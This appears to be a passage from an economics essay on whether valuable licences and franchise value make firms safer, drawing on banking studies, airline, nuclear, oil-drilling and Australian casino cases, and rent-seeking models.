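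Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, compared existing banks in towns that crossed the population line with those in towns that stayed just below it. They used the balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904 and the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. In the decade after a census, towns above the line gained between 0.21 and 0.27 fewer new banks on average. Existing banks there expanded their lending by 12 to 15 percentage points less, and their failure rate was about 8 percentage points lower. Better management is unlikely to explain these differences, since good bankers had no reason to live in towns of 6,100 people rather than 5,900.

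Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth"*, reran the analysis and reproduced almost all of it. Most results survived their further checks. But three sets of estimates generally lost statistical significance when they dropped the highest and lowest 1 per cent of values, and some results also changed when they added earlier values of the outcome as a control. They caution that both checks can discard useful observations, so the checks weaken the finding but don't overturn it. A comparison of towns with populations close to 6,000 also cannot show how protection would affect a large modern bank.

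Even if the numbers are right, there is more than one possible explanation. Protected banks may have lent more cautiously because they had more to lose, or they may have failed less often because each loan earned them a wider margin. Safer banks also had a downside for their towns, since Carlson and colleagues found that economic activity was lower where banks lent less.

Cheap deposits are one source of franchise value. A bank has market power over its depositors if it can keep paying them little when interest rates rise elsewhere. Li and Song (2023), in *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking*, measured this for 3,437 American banks between 1996 and 2020. When the Federal Reserve's main interest rate rose by one percentage point, the average bank's interest costs rose by only 0.34 points over the following year. Li and Song compared this response with each bank's risk-weighted assets,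 a total that counts risky loans in full and safer assets at a discount. Banks whose costs responded one standard deviation less than average had 7.2 per cent fewer risk-weighted assets per dollar of capital. The difference was 5.7 per cent after they controlled for size, sources of funding and number of branches.

To check whether banks with cheap deposits simply operate in places with safer borrowers, Li and Song compared banks that operated only in the same county. The link between cheap deposits and lower risk-taking remained. The gap in risk-taking shrank substantially after 2009, when the Federal Reserve held its rate near zero. No bank could then pay its depositors much less than its rivals did, so market power over depositors was worth little. If better management explained the gap, a fall in interest rates alone would not have shrunk it. But regulators were also rewriting the rules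 for banks in those years, so the timing is only suggestive.

### How competition could make banks safer

A bank that faces little competition can also charge its borrowers more, which may lead them to take more risks. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) modelled this possibility in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose either a safe project that returns $120 for certain or a risky one that returns $123 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. If it owes the bank $106, the safe project leaves it with $14 and the risky one with $13.60 on average, so it chooses the safe project. If it owes $110, the safe project leaves it with $10 and the risky one with $10.40 on average, so it chooses the risky project. The business keeps the gain if the project succeeds and leaves the loss to the bank if it fails, just as a bank's owners can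 leave their losses to the deposit insurer.

In this model, more competition lowers interest rates on loans, which leads borrowers to choose safer projects and makes banks less likely to fail. The model by Hellmann and colleagues does not include this effect because its banks choose their own investments and compete only for deposits.

Boyd and De Nicoló assumed that all of a bank's loans succeed or fail together. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, allowed some borrowers to default while others repay, so the interest from those who repay helps to cover the losses on the rest. For example, a bank might make 100 loans of $1 each, owe its depositors $103 and recover nothing from borrowers who default. If it charges 10 per cent interest, it can survive six defaults, because the other 94 borrowers repay $103.40. If competition forces its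 rate down to 6 per cent, the lower rate makes defaults less common, but the bank can survive only two.

New entrants push down loan rates, which improves borrowers' behaviour but reduces banks' interest income. In a market with one or two banks, loan rates are so high that the improvement in borrowers' behaviour usually matters more, and entry makes failure less likely. Once there are many banks, the lost income matters more, and further entry makes failure more likely. The relationship between competition and failure is therefore usually U-shaped. To apply this, a regulator would need to know which side of the U the market was on, which the model alone cannot show.

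Competition can also make a banking system safer by removing its weakest banks. *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener's study of American national banks in the 1920s and 1930s, found that branch banking increased competition and forced weak banks out. Individual banks can become more likely to close in such a period even as the system grows stronger, so researchers who count bank failures might reach the opposite conclusion from those who study the whole system.

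These opposing effects may roughly cancel out on average. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado About Nothing?*, Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) analysed 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that competition had little effect on stability in either direction, even after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020), in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, confirmed this finding and reached the same result with 35 studies that the original had not included. They were less able to reproduce its explanations of why the estimates differ, which changed with how they coded the data.

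The meta-analysis is a strong reason not to expect much from a general policy of restricting bank competition, but it is weaker evidence against an effect of franchise value on conduct. The studies it covers measure competition in different ways, and competition is only one influence on a charter's value. If the U-shaped theory is right, a study that fits a straight line across both sides of the U can also find no effect because two real, opposite effects cancel out.

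### Before and after the 2007–2008 crisis

Charter value's effect on risk-taking seems to have changed over time. Furlong and Kwan studied American banking companies from 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value clearly restrained risk-taking in the earlier years, when charters were worth little. The effect was weaker in the later years, although charters were worth much more. Furlong and Kwan point to higher capital as a likely reason. When owners already have a lot of their own money at stake, the charter adds less to their caution. Uninsured lenders had also begun to charge risky banks more, so taking risks cost the owners money even before the bank failed.

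Another possible reason is that large banks had come to expect a rescue. The ten largest bank holding companies held 35.4 per cent of the industry's assets in 1992 and 60.6 per cent in 2004. The 1991 reform set out when the government could treat a bank as too big to fail, and Furlong and Kwan suggest this may have made rescues easier for investors to predict.

In *Charter value, risk-taking and systemic risk in banking*, Bakkar, Rugemintwari and Tarazi (2020) found that before the crisis, the very large banks with the most valuable charters, as measured by *Q*, took more risk, especially if they were pursuing fast growth. During and after the crisis, those with more valuable charters took less risk.

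Part of the explanation may be that *Q* measures more than franchise value. Gan breaks a bank's market value down into the book value of its assets, its current and future excess profits, and the value of the government's guarantee. Only the excess profits are franchise value, but the guarantee also raises *Q*. Two banks could each have a *Q* of 1.05 for different reasons. One expects to earn unusually high profits for years, which its owners would lose if it failed. Investors value the other highly because they expect the government to rescue it, and this guarantee is worth more if the bank takes more risk. A researcher or regulator who relied on *Q* would treat the two banks as the same.

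Market power over depositors does not have this problem, and it better predicted which banks would suffer. In Li and Song's sample, the third of banks with the most market power had loan losses of 0.83 per cent of assets in the recession that followed the crisis, compared with 1.33 per cent for the third with the least. The bailouts of 2008 and 2009 then seem to have widened the difference between strong and weak banks. Recipients with low charter values and little capital had more incentive to take risks afterwards than banks that received no money, while recipients with high charter values and plenty of capital had less.

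### What the result depends on

The evidence that banks take fewer risks when they have more to lose is stronger than the evidence that restricting competition is beneficial. The Texas thrifts and the nineteenth-century towns are the best evidence that protection from competition can reduce risk-taking, but Gan notes that banks with market power also charge more for loans, pay less on deposits and tend to run inefficiently. Li and Song's results suggest that the source of the protection matters. A bank that profits from cheap deposits has more to lose without having to charge its borrowers more, so it does not need to push them into the riskier projects that worried Boyd and De Nicoló.

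The effect also depends on people other than the owners bearing part of the loss, since owners who bore all of it would be careful even without a valuable charter. Gan attributes the harm from competition to deposit insurance, which removes depositors' reason to watch the bank. But competition can increase risk-taking without insurance. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) explains that nineteenth-century national banks had neither deposit insurance nor a central bank to rescue them, yet took more risks where rivals could enter cheaply. Apparently it was enough that depositors and others shared the losses when a bank failed. Insurance probably strengthens the temptation to take risks, so a valuable charter has more to counteract.

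Banking is also unusual because owners can lose their charter without anyone proving misconduct. A bank that gambles and loses becomes insolvent, and the regulator only has to establish that its debts exceed its assets. Revocation is therefore likely for the risks that worry the public, provided that someone checks the accounts. In Texas, according to Gan, supervisors did not examine most thrifts between 1983 and 1985, and regulators later allowed some troubled thrifts to continue with very little capital.

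Bank regulators can measure capital, so they can require more of it without keeping anyone out of the market. In the 1990s, higher capital seems to have partly replaced the charter's value as a restraint on risk-taking. Regulators without a comparable measure would have to rely more on the value of the licence, and would find it harder to tell when to revoke it. A casino or an AI developer can do serious harm while remaining solvent, so it would lose its licence only if a regulator discovered the harm and chose to act.

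## Safety and licence loss in airlines, nuclear power and casinos

There is also some evidence outside banking that firms are safer when they have more to lose from failure. But regulators have repeatedly found serious violations and let the offenders stay in business.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines have fewer accidents after profitable years. She used the records of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986, and defined an accident as any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. She measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits. She also controlled for the length of an airline's flights, its experience,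 its foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all airlines in the same year.

An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a fairly typical difference, had about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. An airline with 500,000 departures a year would avoid about one accident every eight years. The estimate is imprecise and falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. But when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, the link became stronger and more precise, so better management probably doesn't explain the link.

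The link seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. Among the smallest, a one-point rise in margin went with 2 to 3 per cent fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect among the largest. Accidents are too rare to establish that the groups differ, so she also looked at less serious incidents, such as near misses, between 1981 and 1986. A one-point rise in margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but with more at large ones. These figures are less reliable because airlines have some discretion over what they report. Rose suggests that regulators may supervise the largest airlines more tightly, so that their finances affect safety less.

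These results fit the franchise-value account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that an airline that has just lost money may put off maintenance because it lacks the cash, however much its future is worth. Rose could not separate the two effects. Last year's margin is also a poor guide to franchise value, since a new airline can lose money while it builds a valuable business.

Airline deregulation tests the effect of protection on safety more directly. Until 1978 the US government limited entry to the airline industry and controlled routes and fares. Rose found no increase in accident risk after deregulation, although safer technology could have hidden a small one. She warned that judging whether deregulation was a good idea would also require knowing how it affected profits and whether airlines had previously spent the right amount on safety.

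A later study by Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, it found that accidents were about 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its profitability goal. Madsen suggested that managers who are close to a target trim safety spending to reach it, perhaps without quite realising it. If he is right, a profitable airline with a valuable future can still compromise safety to avoid narrowly missing its profit target.

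### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

American nuclear power offers a test of how increased competition affects safety. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs, whereas the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these owners would neglect safety to save money.

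Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that stayed with utilities, which removes national trends, such as better equipment, that affected both groups. She found that safety improved after the sales. In a 2014 summary for a London School of Economics blog, she reported fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at the sold plants, and less exposure of workers to radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the same sales also raised generation by 10 percentage points, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

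Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant has to shut down, and shutdowns became more expensive for owners. Nuclear plants are cheap to run once built, so they earned large operating profits whenever they were producing. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour and spends $20 a megawatt-hour producing it. A 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $480,000 a day, or $14.4 million in total. If price regulation let the owner recover nine-tenths of that from customers, shareholders would lose only about $1.4 million.

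The improvement may be smaller than Hausman first estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the emergency shutdown data and corrected what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that competition made the reactors less safe, which was the original fear. But neither analysis can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and a plant could have few minor events while its chance of a major accident was rising.

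If Hausman is right, safety improved because the owner stood to lose income if the plant stopped running, and that income did not depend on keeping rivals out. The owner had sunk its money into a plant that could earn it back only by running. Hausman stresses that this works only if someone can stop an unsafe plant from running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had done so shortly before the sales. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 1997 that Millstone, Salem and Cooper, three plants that had shut down over safety problems, could not restart without the commission's approval. GAO still thought the number of problems at some plants raised doubts about how well the NRC's oversight was working.

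Hausman adds that the owner of a plant close to permanent closure might skip some repairs because it has few future profits to protect. Cheap electricity also weakens the incentive. At a price of $25 instead of $40, the owner in the example loses only $120,000 per day of shutdown.

### Making Texas drillers pay for failure

Drilling for oil and gas can pollute water and cause blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled. Owners are also supposed to plug wells that are no longer useful, which costs money and earns none. Many Texas drillers were far too small to pay for a serious accident. According to the appendix to the study discussed below, four-fifths of them had yearly revenues of about $1 million or less, and a fifth had less than $27,000. If a driller went bankrupt, the state inherited its wells.

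In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every driller to post a bond. The driller pays a premium to an insurer, which then covers environmental costs that the driller leaves unpaid. Starting in March 2002, the state enforced the rule as each firm renewed its yearly operating licence. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to measure the bond's effect.

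The rule drove out many small firms. Boomhower estimates in *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* that about 28 per cent of the smallest fifth of drillers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17 per cent a year earlier. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7 per cent. Small firms that remained cut their output by about 5 per cent, and larger companies took over many of the wells that small firms gave up.

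Safety improved substantially. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule applied to them and about three a month afterwards. The rate of water-protection violations fell by about 23 per cent and that of blowouts by about 69 per cent. To check whether a national change was responsible, Boomhower compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no new bond rule. This reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 per cent. The blowout figures cover the whole state, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from small firms.

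Safety improved partly because firms took more care and partly because careless firms left the market. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers charged drillers with poor safety records more, and those with the worst records left. Violations by large drillers hardly changed, probably because they had always had enough money to be worth suing.

Protected profits do not explain Boomhower's result. The bond was a condition of a qualification licence, and it made drilling less profitable. The surviving firms could not have gained much from their rivals' exit either, because Texas producers sell into a much larger market and losing a tiny driller does not raise the price of oil. Boomhower's study therefore gives the clearest evidence of the three that firms take more care when they bear the cost of failure, even without a scarcity rent. Hausman's nuclear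 results also support this, though less firmly. Rose's airline results are consistent with the franchise-value account, but profits may have improved safety simply because they paid for maintenance.

The bond did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed, out of more than 150,000 inactive ones. At least eight had burst with brine since October 2024. The state cannot enforce its new rules on plugging until September 2027.

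One reason may be that companies can sell a liability to someone less able to pay for it. Suppose a well can earn another $10,000 in profit but will cost $30,000 to plug. It is worth minus $20,000 to a solvent owner, but $10,000 to a company that plans to go bankrupt before plugging it. Both gain from a sale, and the state has to pay for the plugging. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of American well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. Wells that changed hands produced about as much as others but were less likely to be plugged. A regulator that relies on firms having something to lose therefore has to watch who buys hazardous assets as well as who first receives a licence.

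### Crown Melbourne

The Texas bond paid out without anyone having to close a large business, but casino regulators in Australia faced a harder decision. Crown Melbourne holds the only casino licence in the state of Victoria. In February 2021 an inquiry in neighbouring New South Wales found Crown unfit to open its new Sydney casino, partly because it had allowed money laundering in Melbourne and Perth. Victoria then set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, under the former judge Ray Finkelstein.

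Finkelstein reported in October 2021 that Crown's conduct had been "illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative". He found Crown unsuitable to hold the licence but advised against cancelling it immediately, because closure would hurt the state's economy and many innocent people, and because Crown had begun to reform. More than 10,000 people worked at the casino complex.

The government instead appointed a special manager to oversee Crown for two years. The casino stayed open and Crown kept its profits, but the manager could inspect its records and overrule its board. Parliament also changed the law so that Crown would automatically lose its licence at the end of the two years unless the regulator was satisfied that it had become suitable. In March 2024 the regulator decided that it had, and Crown kept the licence.

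Crown was punished with fines. Before 2021 the Victorian regulator could fine it at most A$1 million for a disciplinary breach. Parliament then raised the limit to A$100 million. In 2022 the regulator fined Crown A$80 million for letting Chinese customers pay for gambling with bank cards and recording the payments as hotel charges. It fined Crown another A$120 million that year for failing to protect problem gamblers. In 2023 the Federal Court ordered Crown to pay A$450 million for breaking money-laundering laws in Melbourne and Perth.

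These fines would deter another casino only if the chance of being caught were high enough. The card scheme earned Crown an estimated A$32 million in revenue, so an A$80 million fine makes it unprofitable only if the chance of detection is above 40 per cent. Crown ran the scheme from 2012 to 2016, and it came to light only during the royal commission, years after it ended. A casino that expected to go undetected for as long might reasonably have thought the chance was much lower than 40 per cent, and before 2021 it could not have expected so large a fine.

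Crown's shareholders, unlike those of a failed bank, also kept most of their money, even though the company had been found unfit to hold its licence. The American investment firm Blackstone bought Crown in 2022 for A$8.9 billion, or A$13.10 a share. In 2019, before the inquiries, Crown's largest shareholder, James Packer, had agreed to sell part of his stake for nearly the same price, A$13 a share.

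### Star in Sydney

Star Entertainment, which ran Sydney's older casino, suffered a much worse decline. The state regulator commissioned a review by the lawyer Adam Bell, who in 2022 found Star unsuitable to hold its licence. That October the regulator fined Star A$100 million and suspended the licence, but the casino stayed open under a manager the regulator appointed. In 2024 a second review by Bell found Star still unsuitable, and the regulator again chose a fine and more supervision over cancelling the licence.

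Star's business partners included Suncity, a Macau company that brought rich gamblers to casinos and had its own private room at the Sydney site. According to Filipe (2026), in *Tribunal*, the corporate regulator alleged in court that cash had arrived at the tables in insulated bags, in bundles of A$50 notes held together with rubber bands, while staff blocked the security cameras with blankets. Phil Crawford, the departing head of the state's casino regulator, said that nobody knew how much money criminals had laundered through Star but that it would be billions (Head Topics, *Phil Crawford leaves NSW casino watchdog after decade of gambling regulation*). He could not explain why no one had stopped it sooner, since the problems seemed obvious once his staff began to look.

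Crown was declared unfit in February 2021, which should have given its rival Star a strong reason to reform. But the Federal Court later found that Star had failed to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme from November 2016 to November 2022, according to International Business Times' *Bally's Australian Subsidiary Fined $183 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Violations*. Such systems take time to repair, so the dates do not prove that Star ignored the warning, but they suggest that the warning was not enough to make it comply quickly.

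By 2025 Star was close to collapse. The American casino company Bally's and the Mathieson family, Star's largest existing shareholder, led an investment of A$300 million to rescue it. Bally's took control in late November 2025, according to ReadWrite's *Star Entertainment CFO and COO exit after Bally's takeover* (2025). Star still lost A$307 million in the year to June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Australia's Star Entertainment warns tough conditions to persist after annual loss*.

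In October 2026 the Federal Court fined Star A$260 million for its money-laundering failures. The financial-crime agency AUSTRAC had asked for A$400 million, and Star had argued that a fine above A$100 million would force it into liquidation. The judge gave it 19 months to pay in four equal instalments. Otago Daily Times' *Aussie casino given monster fine for money-laundering breaches* described the company as on the brink of administration, a form of bankruptcy protection. Its casinos were still open four years after it was first found unfit to run the one in Sydney.

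A regulator cannot simply replace revocation with an unlimited fine, because a casino may be unable to pay it. Star had A$239 million in available cash and A$80 million in restricted deposits, so a fine of A$400 million would have exceeded the two combined. International Business Times reports that the judge reduced the penalty because of Star's reforms and the state fines it had already paid, so the threat of liquidation may not have decided the amount. But a court that wants a casino to survive cannot fine it much more than it can pay or borrow, so the judgment-proof problem limits fines as well as lawsuits.

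### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

A regulator may also hesitate to close a plant for a few weeks. In 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor in South Carolina. The NRC asked the owners of similar plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. One of these plants was Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close it sooner, but then agreed to let it run until the middle of February.

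When workers inspected the reactor's lid, they found cracks and a hole about the size of a football, where leaking boric acid had eaten through some six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick, which engineers had not designed for the purpose, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded in late 2002 that the agency had allowed the inspection to be delayed largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy, but the agency's chairman disputed this. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading information about earlier inspections, so the staff knew less about the danger than they should have.

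Davis-Besse also shows why a profitable reactor is not necessarily a safe one. Higher daily earnings increase what the owner loses from a long shutdown after an accident, but they also increase what it loses by stopping for an inspection. Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million. The owner of the reactor in the earlier example, which loses $14.4 million in a 30-day shutdown, would stop early for an inspection only if waiting raised the chance of a $600 million loss by at least 2.4 percentage points. A smaller increase might still be unacceptable to the people living nearby, who would bear much of the harm from an accident.

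FirstEnergy also paid an NRC fine of $5.45 million and, in 2006, $28 million to settle a criminal case. Together, the two penalties were about one-eighteenth of the cost of the shutdown. This supports Hausman's view that the lost income is the real punishment for a reactor owner. The prospect of losing that income gives operators who remember Davis-Besse good reason to inspect early, but it evidently did not deter FirstEnergy, perhaps because the company underestimated the damage. The NRC did not revoke the plant's licence. It let the plant restart in 2004 and in 2015 extended the licence to 2037.

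### When many firms are in trouble at once

Single cases may be unrepresentative, since the most famous are often those where regulators performed worst. Enough banks fail to allow a broader comparison. Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, studied failing banks in 21 emerging-market countries in the 1990s. They estimated how a government's likelihood of closing or taking over a failing bank at any given time changed with the health of the country's other banks.

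Governments were less likely to act when the banking system was weak. This pattern remained after Brown and Dinç controlled for financial crises, the state of the economy, the tendency to protect very large banks and the risk that one bank's failure would spread to others. Governments therefore seem to treat a bank more leniently partly because other banks are weak too.

The practical reason is that a healthy bank can buy a failing one, but when most banks are weak, none can afford to, so closing one means selling its loans cheaply to outsiders.

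Leniency can be justified if it gives firms time to recover, but *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* suggests that it can also make the eventual damage worse. The study compares American states where troubled institutions received more or less leniency during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. To avoid confusing the effects of leniency with its causes, it uses differences in how widely a certain type of bank charter had spread in the 1800s. Lending and property activity were higher in the lenient states at first, then fell further after the leniency ended in 1989. The estimates imply that stricter regulation could have prevented the national recession of 1990–91, but that is a lot to conclude from one study.

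### Why valuable licences are hard to revoke

A casino that earns large profits usually also employs many people, pays a lot of tax and supports nearby hotels and restaurants. Its owner has a reason to follow the rules to protect those profits, but the jobs and taxes also make the government less willing to close it. In the deterrence condition, *q* may therefore fall as *V* rises, so a more valuable licence does not always strengthen the threat of losing it.

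However, the two need not rise and fall together. New York could have revoked a million-dollar taxi medallion without passengers noticing, because thousands of other cabs could have carried them. Victoria had no second casino, and a new operator would have needed either Crown's buildings or several years to build its own. Revocation is hard for the state when no replacement is available, and a government creates that problem for itself when it grants an exclusive licence. Governments can also become dependent on a supplier without limiting the number of licences, as could happen with an AI developer.

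Dependence also affects regulators who have not been captured. Finkelstein condemned Crown harshly but advised against closing it immediately. The NRC's staff were ready to order Davis-Besse to shut down but then accepted a compromise. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, since closure was sure to cause losses, while its value as punishment or prevention was less certain. But future offenders learn from such decisions that they are likely to get another chance, and a regulator deciding one case has little reason to give full weight to that effect.

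### Penalties short of revocation

The usual reply is that regulators do not need to revoke licences often, because they can use milder penalties that are easier to impose. Suppose a casino has a licence worth A$2 billion and could gain A$50 million from misconduct. The regulator has a 30 per cent chance of catching it, but would revoke the licence in only one of every 50 cases it detects. The expected loss from revocation is A$12 million, which is too little to deter the casino. If the regulator also fines every offender it catches A$200 million, a tenth of the licence's value, the expected loss rises by A$60 million to A$72 million, which is enough to deter the misconduct.

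Suspension can work in a similar way if the holder loses its income while it lasts. The owner of a nuclear plant that must stay closed until the NRC is satisfied loses money every day, so it has a strong incentive to fix the problem. Suspending Star's licence put less direct pressure on its owners because the casino kept trading under a manager. An imposed manager can still prevent further misconduct, and executives may dislike losing control even when shareholders keep the profits.

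Star's shares fell about 97 per cent, from more than A$3.80 before AUSTRAC sued to A$0.13 in October 2026. Heavy debts and weak gambling revenue also contributed, so the fall does not measure the effect of the penalties alone. Even so, other casino owners have seen that a company can keep its casino open and still lose almost all its value for shareholders. Crown's owners had a very different experience, so someone deciding how much to spend on compliance could reach different conclusions depending on which company they considered.

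Penalties for individuals avoid some of these difficulties, because punishing an executive does not close the casino. In 2026 an Australian court banned Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, from managing companies for six years and fined him A$700,000 for his handling of money-laundering risks. A personal ban can matter more to an executive than a much larger fine on the company, which falls mostly on shareholders. But the court had to establish what each person knew and should have done. According to Filipe, it found that Bekier and the company's lawyer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, but it cleared seven other former directors.

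Milder penalties also work better if the regulator could still revoke the licence. Crown had to satisfy its special manager or lose its licence automatically, and a plant owner repairs a closed reactor because the NRC can keep it closed. A firm that is certain to survive can treat fines as a cost of doing business and wait for a special manager to leave. Regulators can choose how penalties escalate with repeated or serious violations, but they have to be able to carry out the most severe one.

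## Competing for scarce licences and keeping rivals out

The profits that make a licence worth keeping also lead firms to spend money competing for scarce licences, and the winners often spend more to keep rivals out. Some ways of allocating licences lead firms to waste much of the licences' value on this competition, while others let the government collect that value as revenue.

### How a prize attracts spending

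Economists once measured the harm from a monopoly mainly by the sales it prevented. Suppose a government gives one firm the only licence to sell a product, the price rises from $10 to $12, and yearly sales fall from 100 million units to 90 million. Customers who still buy pay an extra $180 million, but the firm receives that money, so economists left it out and counted only the loss from the sales that no longer happen, about $10 million a year. Estimates made this way were tiny. Arnold Harberger put the loss from monopoly in American manufacturing at no more than 0.1 per cent of national output.

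In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Gordon Tullock objected that estimates of the costs of tariffs and monopolies ignore what people spend to obtain the gains. Stealing a radio only moves it from one owner to another, but burglars spend time and money on stealing, and householders spend money on locks.

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, turned the objection into a way to measure the loss. He assumed that firms compete for a monopoly until nobody expects to profit from trying. In the example, the competition would use up the whole $180 million, so the licence would cost society $190 million a year instead of $10 million. The same method raises Harberger's 0.1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. Posner did not trust that figure either, because Harberger had looked for monopolies among unusually profitable industries and would have missed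 any firm that spent its entire gain on obtaining a monopoly and so reported only a normal profit.

Firms can compete for the profits that regulation creates without spending money on lobbyists. When American regulators kept air fares high, airlines competed by offering better service until their profits were no higher than normal. Passengers benefited from the extra service, but Posner argued that it was worth less to them than it cost.

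*The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) describes how competition for import licences used up resources. Some governments allocated licences for materials in proportion to each firm's factory capacity, which gave firms a reason to build more capacity even when their existing plants were partly idle. Where governments shared licences among all applicants, too many small importers set up. Where officials chose the winners, businessmen travelled to the capital, moved their firms there or hired officials' relatives.

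Krueger used a sample of goods to estimate what Turkish import licences were worth in 1968. Importers paid 1,443 million lira for the goods, including duties and landing charges, and the goods sold wholesale for 3,568 million. She allowed a normal wholesale markup of 50 per cent on the importers' costs and attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. Scaled up to all imports, that came to about 15 per cent of national output. For India in 1964, she valued the rents from import licences and several other controls at 7.3 per cent of national income.

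These figures measure the value of the rents, not what people spent to win them. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, put the cost of rent-seeking at 30 to 45 per cent of India's national output in 1980–81. They covered more kinds of control than Krueger, but they also assumed that contenders spent as much as the rents were worth. Whether that is reasonable depends on how hard people compete.

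### A contest for one licence

Tullock later devised a simple model of such competition, in which spending works like buying raffle tickets. Suppose *n* firms want a licence worth *V* to each of them. Firm *i* spends *xᵢ*, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending, *X*. Its expected profit is

*(xᵢ / X)V − xᵢ*

The firm keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected value of its prize:

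*V(X − xᵢ) / X² = 1*

If all the firms spend the same amount *x*, then *X = nx*. Substituting this into the condition gives

*x = (n − 1)V / n²*

and total spending of

*nx = (n − 1)V / n*

If five contenders compete for a $1 billion licence, each spends $160 million, for a total of $800 million. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, and that chance is worth $200 million, so its expected gain after spending is $40 million. Total spending rises with the number of contenders, from half the licence's value with two to nine-tenths with ten.

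Free entry can use up the rest of the prize. Suppose that preparing an application costs each firm a further $10 million. With ten contenders, each expects to gain $10 million from the contest, which just covers the application, so an eleventh would expect to lose money by joining. The ten firms spend $900 million on the contest and $100 million on applications, which is the full $1 billion, as Posner assumed. Theorists have long disagreed about whether this is typical. Some expected contenders to spend more than the prize is worth and others expected less, as Öncüler and Croson note in *Rent-Seeking for a Risky Rent*.

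The model assumes that the firms are identical and risk-neutral, know what the licence is worth, choose their spending at the same time and cannot recover any of it, and that the spending produces nothing useful. Palda (1999) pointed out in *Improper Selection of High-cost Producers in the Rent-Seeking Contest* that if the firms differ, the contest can do further harm by picking the wrong winner. A firm that is good at lobbying may be bad at running a casino. If it costs the winner $20 million a year more than its rival to provide the same service, society loses that amount in addition to what the firms spent on the contest.

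### Why observed lobbying is usually smaller

Firms' visible spending on lobbying rarely comes close to four-fifths of what they hope to gain. Posner's explanation was that the losers do most of the spending. If ten firms each spend $100,000 trying to win a monopoly worth $1 million, the winner's accounts will show only a tenth of the total. The rest goes on failed applications and abandoned campaigns, which attract little attention.

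Extra money may also buy little influence. Suppose a firm's chance of winning depends on *xʳ* instead of *x*, where *r* is below one. Each firm then spends *r* times as much as before. If *r* is 0.1, doubling its spending improves a firm's odds against each rival by only about 7 per cent, and the five contenders would spend $16 million each, or $80 million in total. A regulator that applies clear published standards might have this effect, because it leaves less for a lobbyist to influence.

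A single campaign may also be worth much less than the licence. A campaign that raises the chance of a favourable $1 billion decision by two percentage points is worth at most $20 million. When a whole industry would benefit, each firm is tempted to let the others pay. If ten equal firms share the gain from a law that keeps out newcomers, a firm that pays for the whole campaign receives only a tenth of the benefit.

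A restriction can do harm even when firms spend little to win a licence. If five firms spend only $80 million competing for a licence worth $1 billion, the winner keeps most of the rent, and its customers still pay the higher price.

### Hearings, lotteries, queues and auctions

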